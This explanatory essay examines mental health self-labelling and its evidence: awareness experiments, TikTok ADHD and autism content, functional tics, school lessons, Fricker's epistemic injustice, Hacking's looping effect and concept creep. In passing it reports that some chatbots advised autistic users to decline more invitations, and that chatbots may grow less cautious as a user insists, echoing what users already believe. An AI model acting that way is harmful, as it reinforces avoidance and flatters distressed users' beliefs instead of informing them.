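The older stigma hasn't disappeared, and it varies with the disorder. Altmann and colleagues cite a review in which labels reduced stigma for autism and increased it for schizophrenia. People can also apply the stigma to themselves. According to Ahuvia and colleagues, earlier research linked self-labelling to internalised stigma and a lower quality of life.

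### Symptoms, avoidance and identity

If a label makes people watch for symptoms, they might notice more of them or even develop new ones. This is the more worrying half of the prevalence inflation hypothesis, and the Toronto trial did not support it. A week after the ADHD workshop, participants reported no more ADHD symptoms, memory lapses or distress than the control group, although many were still wondering whether they had ADHD. Foulkes, Winterburn and colleagues, in *The psychological consequences of mental health awareness efforts*, describe two experiments with the same pattern:

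- People who saw an invented social media post that presented anxiety as normal and common were more likely to think that they had an anxiety disorder or might develop one. They did not report more anxiety or stress than people whose post presented anxiety as rare and severe.
- People who had read a broad definition of trauma were more likely, at least 48 hours later, to call a violent film clip they had watched a trauma. They had no more PTSD-like symptoms than people who had read a narrow definition.

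In these experiments, people relabeled their distress, but its level stayed the same. Expectations do seem to produce symptoms of some other conditions. Sandra and Inzlicht cite studies in which people watched videos about "wind turbine syndrome", which has no scientific basis, and then reported more complaints such as headaches after exposure to sham turbine noise. Headaches may respond to expectation more quickly than forgetfulness does. The Toronto researchers also caution that they changed their symptom questionnaire to cover one week instead of six months, which may have made it less sensitive. A label could also take months to produce symptoms, and the trial ended after seven days.

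Labels might cause harm by encouraging avoidance. Someone who decides that they have an anxiety disorder may stop going to parties, and so never find out that they could have coped. Their anxiety then persists and seems to confirm the label. Sandra and Inzlicht acknowledge that the long-term studies they reviewed did not test whether this kind of reinforcement caused the harm. In the Australian survey, people who applied the depression label to one of the mild cases had about twice the odds of having recently missed half days of their own normal activities because of distress. This is only a correlation, and it appeared for just one of the cases. A chatbot that has been told about the label could add to the problem. When users disclosed their autism, some models advised them to decline more invitations.

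A label can also become part of someone's identity. Psychologists who study illness identity distinguish between acceptance, where people see the illness as one part of their life, and engulfment, where it dominates their view of themselves. Acceptance tends to go with better outcomes than engulfment. This distinction may explain why some people find a label liberating and others feel trapped by it.

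Researchers followed 427 sixth-graders for two years. Children who adopted a mental illness label for themselves lost self-esteem, and those who dropped such a label gained some. Following the same children over time provides stronger evidence than a single survey, but a child may drop the label because they are getting better, and that improvement alone could raise their self-esteem.

### The case for self-labelling

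The people in the workshop trial probably didn't have the disorder, but many people who diagnose themselves are right or nearly right. *I Haven't Been Diagnosed, but I Should Be* analysed symptom questionnaires from a national panel and a group of college students. People who had no diagnosis but thought they should have one scored almost as high as people who reported a diagnosis. The match was closest for depression, generalised anxiety and insomnia, whose names more or less describe the symptoms. The match may be worse for ADHD, which patients' self-ratings barely helped to identify at the clinic near Turin.

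People also fail to label problems they have. In the survey by Ahuvia and colleagues, an estimated 39.0% of students met the criteria for major depression, but only 22.2% labelled themselves as depressed. Even if everyone who used the label met the criteria, about one student in six had probable depression and didn't call it that. A chatbot that never mentioned depression would not help these students recognize it.

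Waiting for a professional diagnosis is not always realistic. Sandra and colleagues warn about false self-diagnosis, but they also write that clinicians miss ADHD in women and adults. Reddit users described waits of several years for an assessment and costs they could not afford, which left them to choose between a label they had found themselves and no explanation. Some called a clinical diagnosis a privilege.

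In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker gives a moral argument that supports them. She describes "hermeneutical injustice", which a person suffers when they can't make sense of an important experience, or can't make others understand it, because their society has no concept for it. The concept is missing because people like them have had too little say in forming the concepts that everyone uses, which makes this an injustice and not just bad luck.

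One of Fricker's examples is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly groped her. She applied for unemployment benefits, but she had no accepted term for what had driven her out, and the claim failed. Women who met to discuss her case found that all of them had similar experiences, and they coined the term "sexual harassment".

Wendy Sanford became depressed after her son was born, and both she and her husband blamed her for it. At a women's discussion group she heard about postpartum depression, and within 45 minutes she understood that her depression was not a personal failing.

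The argument extends to ADHD. If doctors formed their picture of the disorder mainly from restless boys, a quiet, inattentive girl could grow up believing she was lazy. A chatbot that mentions inattentive ADHD to her at forty gives her a concept she should have had much earlier. On this view, a chatbot that withholds diagnostic terms until a psychiatrist has given an opinion helps prolong the injustice.

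Fricker's argument gives people a strong claim to learn the concept, but it doesn't establish that the concept applies to them. Wood knew firsthand what the professor had done and lacked only a word for it. A woman who can't concentrate, however, can't tell by introspection whether the cause is ADHD, depression or poor sleep.

### When the concept is the wrong one

A concept can also keep a person from understanding their own experience. Fricker's example is Edmund White's autobiographical novel about a boy who grows up gay in 1950s America. The concepts he has for his feelings class them as a sickness, and psychiatrists at the time listed homosexuality as a disorder. This official concept made it harder for him to find a better one.

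A wrong label can do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose a man can't concentrate because he has sleep apnoea, which stops his breathing dozens of times a night. If he concludes that he has ADHD, he may buy planners, join a forum, and cite ADHD whenever his wife asks why he is so tired and scattered. Without the label, he might have kept looking for a cause and ended up at a sleep clinic.

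Clinicians can make the same mistake. *Problem-sustaining patterns* (Voerman, Strijbos and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined patient whose symptoms fit borderline personality disorder about as well as other diagnoses. Once the patient is diagnosed with it, both patient and therapist tend to explain as much as they can by an unstable self-image, a central feature of the disorder. If the diagnosis had been bipolar II disorder, they might have explained the same behaviour differently and just as well. The paper calls this reification, which means treating a simplified model as a fact about the individual.

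A label can also draw attention away from a person's circumstances. Participants in the workshops that led to Voerman and colleagues' proposal objected that the concept of mental disorder attributes complex social problems to individuals. Sanford came to see her depression as the result of both physical changes and her isolation as a new mother. If the group had told her only about hormones, she would still have stopped blaming herself, but she might not have seen that she needed company.

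Both arguments can be right, because a person who has only one concept for their trouble can't compare it with others. Someone who struggles to concentrate can better judge why if they hear about ADHD together with poor sleep, depression and overwork. The Toronto trial suggests that giving people this kind of context needn't mean withholding useful information. Participants who had the nocebo lesson got the same ADHD material as the others, but fewer of them came away thinking they might have ADHD.

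## What happened when diagnostic content spread on social media

Many people first suspected they had ADHD after watching TikTok videos. These videos are the closest precedent for labels from chatbots, and they are easier to study because researchers can collect them, count their views and show them to volunteers.

### How accurate the videos are

In 2022, Yeung and colleagues had a psychiatrist and a psychiatry resident judge 100 popular TikTok videos about ADHD, and the two classed 52% as misleading and 21% as useful. In *A double-edged hashtag* (2025), Karasavva, Miller and colleagues judged individual claims instead of whole videos. They took the 100 most viewed videos under #ADHD on one day in January 2023 and excluded two that gave no information about ADHD. The other 98 lasted 38 seconds on average, and the 90 with a recorded view count had a total of almost 496 million views.

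Two clinical psychologists, each with more than 20 years of experience with ADHD, checked every claim about symptoms. They matched 48.7% of the claims to an ADHD symptom in the DSM, a generous count because a claim passed if either psychologist accepted it. Of the claims that failed, at least one psychologist thought that 68.5% (about a third of all claims) described normal human experience, 42.0% described a symptom common to several disorders, and 18.2% described a different disorder. These categories overlap because the psychologists sometimes disagreed.

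A claim can fail this test without being false. Someone who says they cry easily because of their ADHD may be right, although the DSM doesn't list crying as a symptom. But a viewer who also cries easily would be mistaken to conclude from that alone that they have ADHD. Only 1.4% of the videos mentioned that people without ADHD can have the same experience. Half the creators sold products or asked for money.

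Viewers may value these videos for reasons other than accuracy. *Autism and Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Content in Highly Viewed TikTok Videos* found that most of the content shared personal experiences, often with humour, and that one theme was appreciation for community support.

News reports in March 2026 made the accuracy figures look better confirmed than they are. *ADHD and autism misinformation on social media linked to youth self-diagnoses* (Fox, 2026) covered a University of East Anglia review of 27 studies, which gave error rates on TikTok of 52% for ADHD and 41% for autism. Earlier studies had reported exactly these percentages, so the review was most likely repeating them. The Miami Herald reported that an expert had linked inaccurate posts to a rise in young people who believe they have these conditions. But the review examined the quality of posts, which can't show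 what viewers came to believe.

### What viewers take from them

Karasavva and colleagues also showed 843 students at a Canadian university the five videos that the psychologists had rated highest and the five they had rated lowest. Of these students, 198 had an ADHD diagnosis, 421 had diagnosed themselves and 224 did not think they had ADHD. The students said whether they would recommend each video to someone who wanted to understand ADHD, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

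The psychologists had given the best videos an average of 3.60 and the worst 1.10. The students gave them 2.82 and 2.32. The students could tell the two groups of videos apart, but they saw a much smaller difference.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they had ADHD or, in the third group, that they did not. About half then chose to watch a video in which one of the psychologists explained the ratings. The table shows the average confidence of those who watched it.

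| | At the start | After the ten TikToks | After the psychologist's video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ADHD: confident they don't have it | 5.15 | 4.77 | 5.06 |
| Self-diagnosed: confident they have it | 4.49 | 4.60 | 4.62 |

The TikToks made students without ADHD slightly less sure that they didn't have it, and the psychologist's explanation reversed about three-quarters of that change. Self-diagnosed students became only marginally more confident that they had ADHD, and the explanation didn't reduce their confidence. They may still have been open to criticism, because the psychologist criticised the videos and their belief may have rested on years of their own experience instead. They were also more willing than students without ADHD to watch the psychologist (52% against 40%).

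The experiment had no control group, so answering the same question several times could have caused part of these small changes. In the Toronto workshop trial, which did have a control group, Sandra and colleagues found a larger change in the same direction.

On average, the students guessed that 34% of the population could be diagnosed with ADHD, while Karasavva and colleagues put the rate among adults at 3 to 7%. This kind of error makes a label more convincing. Take the description of ADHD from the last section, which fits 95% of adults with the disorder and 70% of those without it. Someone who recognises themselves in it has about a 7% chance of having ADHD if the true rate is 5%. If they believe the rate is 34%, they should put their own chance at

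0.95 × 0.34 / (0.95 × 0.34 + 0.70 × 0.66) = 0.323 / 0.785, or about 41%.

Students who watched more ADHD content thought ADHD was more common, but the correlation was weak (0.17). People who already think ADHD is common may also watch more videos about it.

### How the feed brings up a diagnosis

Karasavva and colleagues found their videos by searching, but people on TikTok mostly watch what its recommendation system picks. According to *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, the system uses likes and comments, as well as how long someone watches a video, whether they replay it and how fast they swipe it away.

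A 2026 study by Petronis in *Social Science & Medicine* tested whether this system would recommend content about ADHD and autism unprompted. Petronis opened a new account and used it for two months without searching for either condition (described in Aiken, 2026, *How "Dr. TikTok" Suggests a Diagnosis*). In that time TikTok recommended 467 videos about ADHD, autism or "neurodivergence", a broad term that covers both. Petronis analysed the 100 with the most engagement, which together had more than 40 million views.

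Many creators addressed the viewer as "you" or filmed from the viewer's point of view, which made the diagnosis feel personal. Some treated everyday habits, such as arranging pillows or preferring small spoons, as signs of ADHD or autism. Many also dismissed experts and presented self-diagnosis as equal to a clinical assessment.

Aiken, a psychiatrist, concludes that the algorithm, not the user, starts this process. That is true of the first video, but the user's response affects which videos follow. In Prospect Journal's *Just What the Doctor Didn’t Order*, Petronis says that TikTok counts watching a video out of curiosity as interest and "will give you more". A researcher studying such videos can hardly avoid watching them, so the account may have received more of them than an indifferent user would. The figure of 467 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many videos the account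 received in total. The study shows that TikTok can suggest a diagnosis to someone who never asked about one, but a single account can't show how often this happens or whether viewers believe it.

In the group interviews for *Media literacies, platform imaginaries and mental health influencers*, young people described "training" the algorithm by choosing what to interact with. Some found a feed full of mental health videos reassuring because it showed them they were not alone, while others called it "treacherous".

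### The sudden tics of 2019 to 2021

Videos may also have led some teenagers to develop tic-like behaviours. Tics are sudden, repeated movements or sounds, such as blinking or throat-clearing. In Tourette syndrome, the best-known tic disorder, they usually begin gradually in childhood and affect more boys than girls. *Mind the Difference Between Primary Tics and Functional Tic‐like Behaviors* (Müller‐Vahl and Edwards, 2021) reports that from spring 2019, specialists around the world saw young people who had developed tic-like behaviours abruptly. Some doctors first suspected a rare form of Tourette syndrome but soon concluded that the symptoms were functional. Functional symptoms are real and involuntary, but they come from a problem in how the nervous system works, without the damage or disease that would normally explain them.

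Cases of functional tic-like behaviors became much more common during the COVID-19 pandemic. The review *Functional Tic-like Behaviors* describes three early reports from North America and Europe, with five, six and ten patients. All 21 were female, and their average age was about 12 in one report and 14 in the other two.

Doctors suspected videos because tic content had become very popular online and some patients' tics resembled those of well-known influencers. In Germany, some patients shouted the same odd phrases as a YouTuber with Tourette syndrome. *Potential impact of social media and COVID-19 restrictions on adult attention-deficit rates* (Shah, Adamou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Olvera and colleagues, which found that the tics people show on TikTok differ from those of typical tic disorders. A patient whose tics look more like the videos than like ordinary Tourette syndrome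 has probably been influenced by the videos. Some researchers proposed the name "TikTok tics".

Pandemic stress is the main alternative explanation for the rise in tic-like behaviours. Martindale and Mink (2022), in *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors*, point to lockdowns, school closures and isolation, which harmed the mental health of many adolescents. *Functional tic-like behaviours during the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that other neurological and psychiatric conditions worsened at the same time, even in people who had not caught the virus. The link with videos could also have looked stronger than it was, because doctors who had read the first reports would have recognised more cases and teenagers who developed tics may have looked for tic videos afterwards.

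Neither the pandemic nor videos can explain all the cases, because some date from 2019 and doctors described others as early as 1884. Most likely, stress made some teenagers vulnerable and videos influenced the form their symptoms took. Nobody has tested this by randomly assigning teenagers to watch tic videos, which would be hard to justify ethically.

### The prevalence inflation hypothesis

The tics affected relatively few people. In 2023, the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews asked whether mental health awareness might have a subtler effect on many more. Reported mental health problems had increased in Western countries during a decade of campaigns that were supposed to reduce them. Their prevalence inflation hypothesis explains the increase in five steps:

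1. Campaigns, school lessons and social media teach people about the symptoms of mental disorders.
2. Some people recognise and report a real problem that they had not reported before. Foulkes and Andrews call this "improved recognition" and consider it a benefit.
3. Others come to see milder distress as a disorder, which they call "overinterpretation".
4. The label changes how some of these people see themselves and behave, and this makes them worse, for example when they start avoiding what makes them anxious.
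5. The higher numbers prompt more awareness efforts, and the cycle repeats.

Steps 2 and 3 increase the number of reported problems without making anyone feel worse. Only step 4 adds suffering, so the evidence for it needs separate attention.

The experiments on awareness material, including the Toronto trial, support step 3. The Mental Elf's *Mental health awareness*, a clinical psychologist's critique of the 2026 review by Foulkes and colleagues, cautions that many of the studies are small or low-quality, and that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also notes that campaigns such as Time to Change and Beyond Blue improved public attitudes to mental illness, though not everywhere or permanently.

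*Mental health and well-being trends among children and young people* found that the share of 4- to 24-year-olds in England with a reported long-standing mental health condition rose sixfold between 1995 and 2014. Questionnaires that measure distress directly showed no consistent trend over the same period, and scores improved in some age groups. This pattern would appear if people had mainly begun to name their problems differently, but also if real disorders were being recognized better. The increase began before TikTok existed.

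The evidence for step 4 is weaker. In the Australian survey *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey*, people who readily labelled the cases they read about as "depression" were no more distressed than others. In the experiments described in the last section, people relabelled their distress but didn't feel worse, at least in the short term.

Two other studies suggest that the rise in reported problems reflects more than a change in how people report them:

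- *Is the self-reporting of mental health problems sensitive to public stigma* compared English regions between 2009 and 2019. If people had simply become less ashamed to report a disorder, reports should have risen most where stigma fell most, but the regional trends didn't support this. The study tested willingness to admit a problem, however, and someone can misread mild distress as a disorder without any change in stigma.
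- *Secular trends in mental health problems among young people in Norway* points out that answers to the separate questions on symptom questionnaires still relate to each other as they used to. If young people had begun to interpret the questions differently, this pattern should have changed. But the test could miss a change that raised the answers to all the questions by a similar amount.

### What school lessons did to pupils

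School mental health lessons can provide better evidence than trends, because researchers can assign some classes to take them and others not to. Many of these lessons teach whole classes techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) or mindfulness. *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school‐based mental health interventions* (Andrews and Foulkes, 2026) summarises several reviews of the trials.

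One review found that lessons for whole classes reduced depression by 0.07 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.09, measured more than a year later. If the depression estimate is correct, a randomly chosen pupil who took the lessons would be less depressed than one who did not about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the lessons had no effect. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include zero. A more recent review found small benefits for depression and anxiety right after the lessons, but rated only 9 of its 71 studies as high quality.

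Some trials found that pupils got worse. In a review of group programmes based on CBT or mindfulness, about 9% of studies reported at least one negative effect, rising to a third of the high-quality studies. Another review found potential harm in 29% of studies. These percentages count studies, not pupils. A trial that measures many outcomes is more likely to find a negative one by chance, and careful researchers may be more likely to look for harm and report it.

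Bonell and colleagues defend the lessons partly by arguing that a tiny benefit can add up across a whole population. Andrews and Foulkes reply that the benefit would have to be reliable, which the trials have not shown. They also note that much of the evidence of harm comes from pupils whose mental health was already worse, so the lessons could harm those who most need help even if pupils benefit slightly on average.

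The trials are only indirect evidence for prevalence inflation, and Andrews and Foulkes dispute critics' claim that they rely on the trials to support it. The lessons taught therapy techniques as well as facts about symptoms. A pupil who reports more anxiety afterwards may have become more anxious or may simply notice it more. Even so, the trials show that well-meant, professionally designed teaching about mental health can have unwanted effects, so accurate content alone doesn't make it harmless.

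### Overdiagnosis or overdue recognition

Rising diagnoses of ADHD and autism can mean that clinicians are diagnosing people who don't have these conditions, or finding people they used to miss. Shah and colleagues examined referrals to adult services that cover about a tenth of the British population. Between July 2020 and January 2023, monthly referrals for an ADHD assessment tripled from 11 to 33 per 100,000 adults, while British Google searches for "ADHD" rose almost fourfold. Autism referrals rose by about 70%.

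The researchers suggest that lockdowns led people to spend more time on social media, where TikTok showed them ADHD videos they hadn't looked for. Some then searched for more information and asked for an assessment. Searches also rose in the United States, Sweden and India, and rose more where lockdowns were longer and stricter. But four countries are too few to establish this pattern, and the researchers did not measure how many of the people referred had used TikTok.

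Shah and colleagues lean towards recognition as the explanation for the demand. They report about 13 searches for every referral throughout the period, though the published figures work out at roughly 12 at the start and 15 at the end. They conclude that awareness rose generally, and that this doesn't support the worry that unsuitable people drove the demand. The ratio is weak evidence on that point because it doesn't measure how many of the people referred have ADHD. The share diagnosed after a full assessment, tracked over the same years, would be more informative.

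The changing sex ratio of referrals is better evidence for overdue recognition. In the one service with data on sex, two men were referred for every woman in early 2019, but by July 2023 three women were referred for every two men. We would expect this shift if clinicians are now recognizing women they used to miss. It also began before the pandemic, so TikTok is unlikely to be its only cause.

The psychologist Uta Frith, who has studied autism since 1966, argues that clinicians now diagnose it too freely. *Autism spectrum disorder* (Frith, 2026) compares an early survey in Middlesex, which found autism in 4 of every 10,000 children, with a recent figure of 1 in 57 for British schoolchildren, a 44-fold increase. Many of the new cases are teenagers and adults, especially women. In Sweden, the share of autistic people who also have an intellectual disability fell from 55.8% in 2001 to 6.7%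 in 2020.

Frith doubts that doctors are merely catching up on autistic girls they used to miss. If they were, they should by now be diagnosing many more girls in early childhood, but boys still outnumber girls by about three to one among those diagnosed before 15. Among those diagnosed later, the sexes are almost equal. People diagnosed early and late also differ genetically, with late diagnosis more closely tied to ADHD, depression and PTSD. Frith is especially critical of "masking", the idea that autistic people hide their symptoms to fit in. She argues that if masking can explain a complete absence of symptoms, the diagnosis no longer has a lower limit.

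Her evidence makes it likely that "autism" now covers quite different groups of people, but it doesn't settle whether the late diagnoses are wrong. If clinicians still overlook autism in young girls, those girls would be diagnosed as teenagers or adults, and the ratio among early diagnoses would stay the same. Frith accepts that many people in the late group have real and neglected problems, and asks whether another diagnosis would suit them better. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* takes a similar position. It credits the neurodiversity movement, which presents autism as a difference rather than a defect, with helping doctors recognise women they had missed, but criticises online accounts that use autism to explain trauma, anxiety and ordinary sensitivity.

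Both processes can strain the same clinics. In *How spreading mental health information can be (un‐) helpful*, Marcotulli, Foulkes and Stringaris (2025) model how awareness brings in more people who don't have a disorder. The base rate among patients falls, so a larger share of positive results are false, and people who do have a disorder wait longer. A reply, *Managing the consequences of rising mental‐health awareness*, points out that these effects depend on how clinics respond, and that clinics can limit the damage. In December 2025, the government launched an independent review of the rising demand for mental health, ADHD and autism services in England. The review has to consider both explanations.

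### From feeds to chatbots

TikTok can show an ADHD video to someone who wasn't worried about anything, whereas people usually go to a chatbot with a question or a problem. Chatbots are therefore less likely to make large numbers of such people wonder about a disorder. But they could have a stronger effect on each person who does ask, because they respond to what that person has told them, while a creator addresses millions of viewers at once. Foulkes and colleagues list personalised information about someone's own symptoms among the factors that can alter the effect of awareness material. Another factor is whether people identify with the messenger. TikTok probably has more influence here, since it is easier to identify with a creator who describes similar difficulties than with a computer program.

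Unlike chatbot conversations, social media videos are public. Meryl Alper, a researcher at Northeastern University, describes in Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok helping autistic people self-diagnose?* how viewers reflect on a possible diagnosis together in the comments. Other commenters can offer company, and some may object that a supposed symptom, such as losing keys, is common to everyone. Chatbot users don't get these responses from other people unless they take the idea elsewhere, but they also avoid the hostility that self-diagnosed people meet online. The spread of tics is the part of the social media precedent that applies least to chatbots, because a text chat shows no movements to copy.

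A video also gives every viewer the same message. *Beyond awareness* argues that a psychiatric explanation of distress may help people with a serious disorder and harm people who are healthy, and proposes individualised messages, possibly designed with the help of AI. A chatbot could do this by asking about childhood and sleep before it brings up ADHD. It could then recommend an assessment to one person and tell another that a new baby is the more likely cause of their symptoms. In the Canadian experiment, students had to watch a second video to get the context that the TikToks left out, but a chatbot can include such context in its first reply.

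Unlike a video, a chatbot can also disagree with its user. But it may become less cautious as the user insists, while a video keeps whatever caution its creator put into it. TikTok adapts to its users by showing them more videos like those they watched to the end. Both systems can thus give people more of what they already believe, TikTok through its choice of videos and a chatbot through the wording of its replies.

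Social media and chatbots can also act one after the other. In the ADHD experiment by Qin and colleagues, the increasingly convinced user told the chatbot that they identified with ADHD content online. When someone has spent weeks watching such videos alone, the chatbot may be the first to ask how they slept last night.

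## How diagnostic categories change as people adopt them

Experts can change a diagnostic category by revising its criteria. In 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 raised the age by which ADHD symptoms must have appeared from 7 to 12 and lowered the adult threshold from six symptoms to five, so more adults could meet the criteria. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that the people in a category can change it too, by behaving differently once they belong to it. If he is right, chatbots that give many people the same label could eventually change what the label means.

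### Hacking's looping effect

*Making up people*, Hacking's essay in the London Review of Books, describes how classifications and the people classified change each other. Scientists classify people in order to study, help or control them. Those people then change, either because they learn of the classification or because others treat them differently as a result. The old description no longer fits them, so the scientists have to revise it. Hacking calls this the looping effect and describes the people classified as "moving targets".

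His main example is multiple personality. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it. Their first patients had two or three personalities, as the psychiatrists expected, but within a decade the average was 17. Having many personalities became part of the standard description, and therapists tried to draw out more of them. Psychiatrists also came to believe that the cause was sexual abuse in early childhood, which the patient had repressed. Patients then began to recover memories of abuse.

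In a lecture on the same subject, Hacking (2007), in *Kinds of People*, names five elements that affect one another in such cases:

- The classification, here multiple personality disorder.
- The people, whom Hacking describes simply as unhappy and unable to cope.
- The institutions. These included clinics, a professional society and weekend courses for therapists, but also television talk shows.
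- The knowledge, meaning whatever experts and the public took to be true, such as the claim that 5% of the population had the disorder. Hacking includes mistaken beliefs because they affect people as much as correct ones do.
- The experts, who produce this knowledge, judge it and use it with patients.

Talk shows spread the theory that childhood abuse causes multiple personality so widely that a patient could know it before meeting a therapist. But many psychiatrists rejected the diagnosis. Hacking recalls a doctor in Ontario who asked a patient with "multiple personalities" for her health insurance card and said he was treating only the person named on it. Hacking thinks a patient convinced by this doctor would become a very different person from one whose therapist believed in the diagnosis. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder, and patients stopped having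 fully distinct personalities as psychiatrists stopped expecting them.

Sociologists studied the effects of labels long before Hacking. *The role of clinicians in the looping effect* (Gauld, Nicolle and colleagues, 2025) summarises their labelling theory as the view that people change their behaviour to match the category that others put them in. For example, a boy whom everyone treats as a delinquent may start to act like one. Hacking's account differs in two ways. First, people may resist a label as well as conform to it, as gay people did when they took back control of a classification that doctors had treated as an illness. Second, the changed behaviour must then alter the category for there to be a loop.

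Gauld and colleagues add that the second step can happen at two speeds. A clinician may adjust their idea of a diagnosis within weeks or months of listening to patients, while the official criteria take far longer to change. For example, an autistic woman may learn from her diagnosis how to explain her social difficulties, and her clinician may then recognise autism sooner in other women. Looping can therefore make a diagnosis more accurate, provided clinicians take what patients tell them seriously.

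### Whether the category really changes

A diagnosis can change people a great deal without changing the category. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, gives the example of HIV. A positive test may leave someone frightened or ashamed, but doctors don't have to redefine HIV. A loop occurs only if the label changes many people in the same way, and by enough that the old description no longer fits. Tsou accepts that this happened with multiple personality and hysteria but thinks it is much rarer than Hacking suggests.

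An international study of depression found a common core of sadness, joylessness, anxiety and lack of energy. But people express depression differently in different places, with more physical complaints such as headaches in China and more guilt in Western countries. Tsou suggests that looping may produce local variants like these while the core stays the same.

This argument works best for conditions with a known cause, such as a virus. Tsou also treats depression and schizophrenia as biological kinds, but neither has a biological test, so it is harder to tell which part of the description is stable. The argument is also an objection to the claim that looping makes *all* such categories unstable. Hacking sometimes wrote as if he believed this, but he also said that each case may follow a different course. Tsou grants that Hacking's 1995 chapter "The Looping Effects of Human Kinds" was more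 cautious.

Whether a category loops therefore has to be determined separately for each disorder. To show that the ADHD category loops, one would need evidence that people changed because of the label and that psychiatrists revised the criteria in 2013 in response. The revision alone is not enough, because psychiatrists could have made it after noticing adults whom the old criteria had always missed.

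Other critics object that looping isn't unique to people. *Interactive Kinds* (Khalidi, 2009) describes how humans singled out the tamer wolves and, over generations, bred and trained them into dogs, which needed new names and classifications. More recently, after governments classified marijuana as an illegal drug, growers moved their plants to hidden sites and bred much stronger varieties. Tsou adds that botanists now disagree about whether cannabis is one species or several.

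When the anthropologist Mary Douglas pointed out that microbes, like people, adapt to what we do to them, Hacking answered that microbes don't adapt through awareness of what we do. He had also argued that a vaccine kills tuberculosis bacteria, whereas our words for them don't affect them. Khalidi responds that words alone didn't produce multiple personality either, since psychiatrists had to act on the label, and that patients could pick up the expected behaviour without knowing the theory behind it. By 2007, Hacking had given up the idea that "human" or "interactive" kinds form a separate class, though he still held that classifications and people affect each other.

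The point about awareness matters to psychiatry, but whether looping also occurs in dogs makes little difference. A man whose wife has started to attribute his lateness to "executive dysfunction" may come to see himself that way without knowing that she got the phrase from a chatbot, or that it suggests ADHD.

A disorder shaped by a loop can still be real. Khalidi notes that patients with multiple personality could have real symptoms and really suffer, even if a different concept would have given them different symptoms. The same is true of the teenagers whose tic-like behaviours probably took their form from videos.

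Hacking avoids much of this dispute by separating two claims. The first is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. People who believe in the disorder reject this because they think earlier cases went undiagnosed, and sceptics reject it because they think there were no real cases in 1985 either. The second claim is that in 1955 nobody could experience themselves and live among others *as a multiple*, while in 1985 people could. Both sides can accept the second claim, which is the one looping requires. In the London Review of Books essay, Hacking makes the same distinction about high-functioning autism. He thinks it absurd to say that no such people existed in 1950, but true that nobody then could understand themselves that way.

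ADHD in women may be similar. A woman of fifty may have been inattentive all her life, but only recently could she see herself as a "late-diagnosed woman with ADHD", join forums for such women, and retell her schooldays in the way they share.

### Concept creep

A category can also widen without anyone in it behaving differently. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, describe how concepts of harm have gradually expanded vertically, to milder cases, and horizontally, to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. The word has since spread horizontally to offices and the internet, and vertically to acts that happen once or aren't intended. This widening can draw attention to suffering that people used to ignore, but it can also make serious harm seem trivial.

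Haslam (2016), in *Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder*, finds that the DSM has expanded both horizontally, to new kinds of problems, and vertically, to milder cases. Horizontally, the second edition added tics and more sleep problems, the third added social phobia, and the fifth added gambling as an addiction. The clearest vertical example is the widening range of events that can qualify someone for a PTSD diagnosis. In 1980, the event had to be outside the range of usual human experience and distressing to almost everyone. Later editions also accepted witnessing someone else's serious injury, or learning about certain events afterwards. The number of diagnoses rose from 106 to over 300, but this is poor evidence of expansion, because splitting one disorder into eight doesn't extend diagnosis to any new people.

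*Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*, a meta-analysis by Fabiano and Haslam (2020), collected 123 studies in which researchers had diagnosed the same people under two successive editions. Dividing the number of people diagnosed under the newer edition by the number diagnosed under the older one gives a risk ratio. If 12 people are diagnosed under the newer edition and 10 under the older one, the ratio is 1.2. The average of 476 such ratios was 1.0, according to *Kaleidoscope* (2020), a column in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, so the criteria became neither looser nor stricter overall between 1980 and 2013. This complicates Haslam's 2016 claim that diagnostic inflation was "beyond dispute".

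Analyses of the wording of diagnostic criteria had suggested that they were getting looser. Comparing how many people in the same group are diagnosed under each edition is better evidence, because looser wording may make little difference to who gets the diagnosis. This comparison can still miss horizontal creep, because a disorder that is new in the later edition has no earlier rate to compare with. Haslam and colleagues think this kind of expansion may have mattered more.

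They also report that the definitions of some disorders did widen, including those of ADHD and autism. It would be wrong to conclude from this that psychiatric definitions have widened in general.

### Measuring a word's meaning over time

Most people never read the DSM, so researchers also study how writers use psychiatric words. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) explains how to measure both directions of creep in a corpus, a large collection of dated texts.

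For horizontal creep, they take up to 50 sentences containing the word from each five-year period. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers calculate how similar every pair of sentences is. A word's breadth is the average of

1 − similarity

over all the pairs. They repeat this with ten random samples to reduce the effect of chance. Suppose three early sentences about trauma all concern accidents, and their pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The breadth is then (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.3. If three later sentences concern an accident, a divorce and a strict school, the similarities might be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which gives a breadth of 0.6.

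To measure vertical creep, Baes and colleagues look at the five words on either side of the term. They score these words using volunteers' ratings of thousands of English words from 1 (calm) to 9 (agitated). If the words around "trauma" become calmer over the decades, writers are probably using it for less severe events. The researchers also count how often writers add an adjective such as "severe" or "devastating". If more writers specify "severe" mental illness, the term alone may have weakened.

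The evidence for horizontal creep is fairly good. Haslam and colleagues report that "trauma" and "addiction" were used more often and more broadly over time in about 800,000 psychology abstracts. "Addiction" came to refer less to drugs and more to behaviours such as gaming. These changes were less pronounced in general American texts.

The results for vertical creep are less clear. Altmann and colleagues cite research finding that "trauma" came to cover less severe events and that writers increasingly treated anxiety and grief as illnesses. Baes and colleagues describe the findings on the emotional intensity of "anxiety", "depression", "grief", "stress" and "trauma" as mixed.

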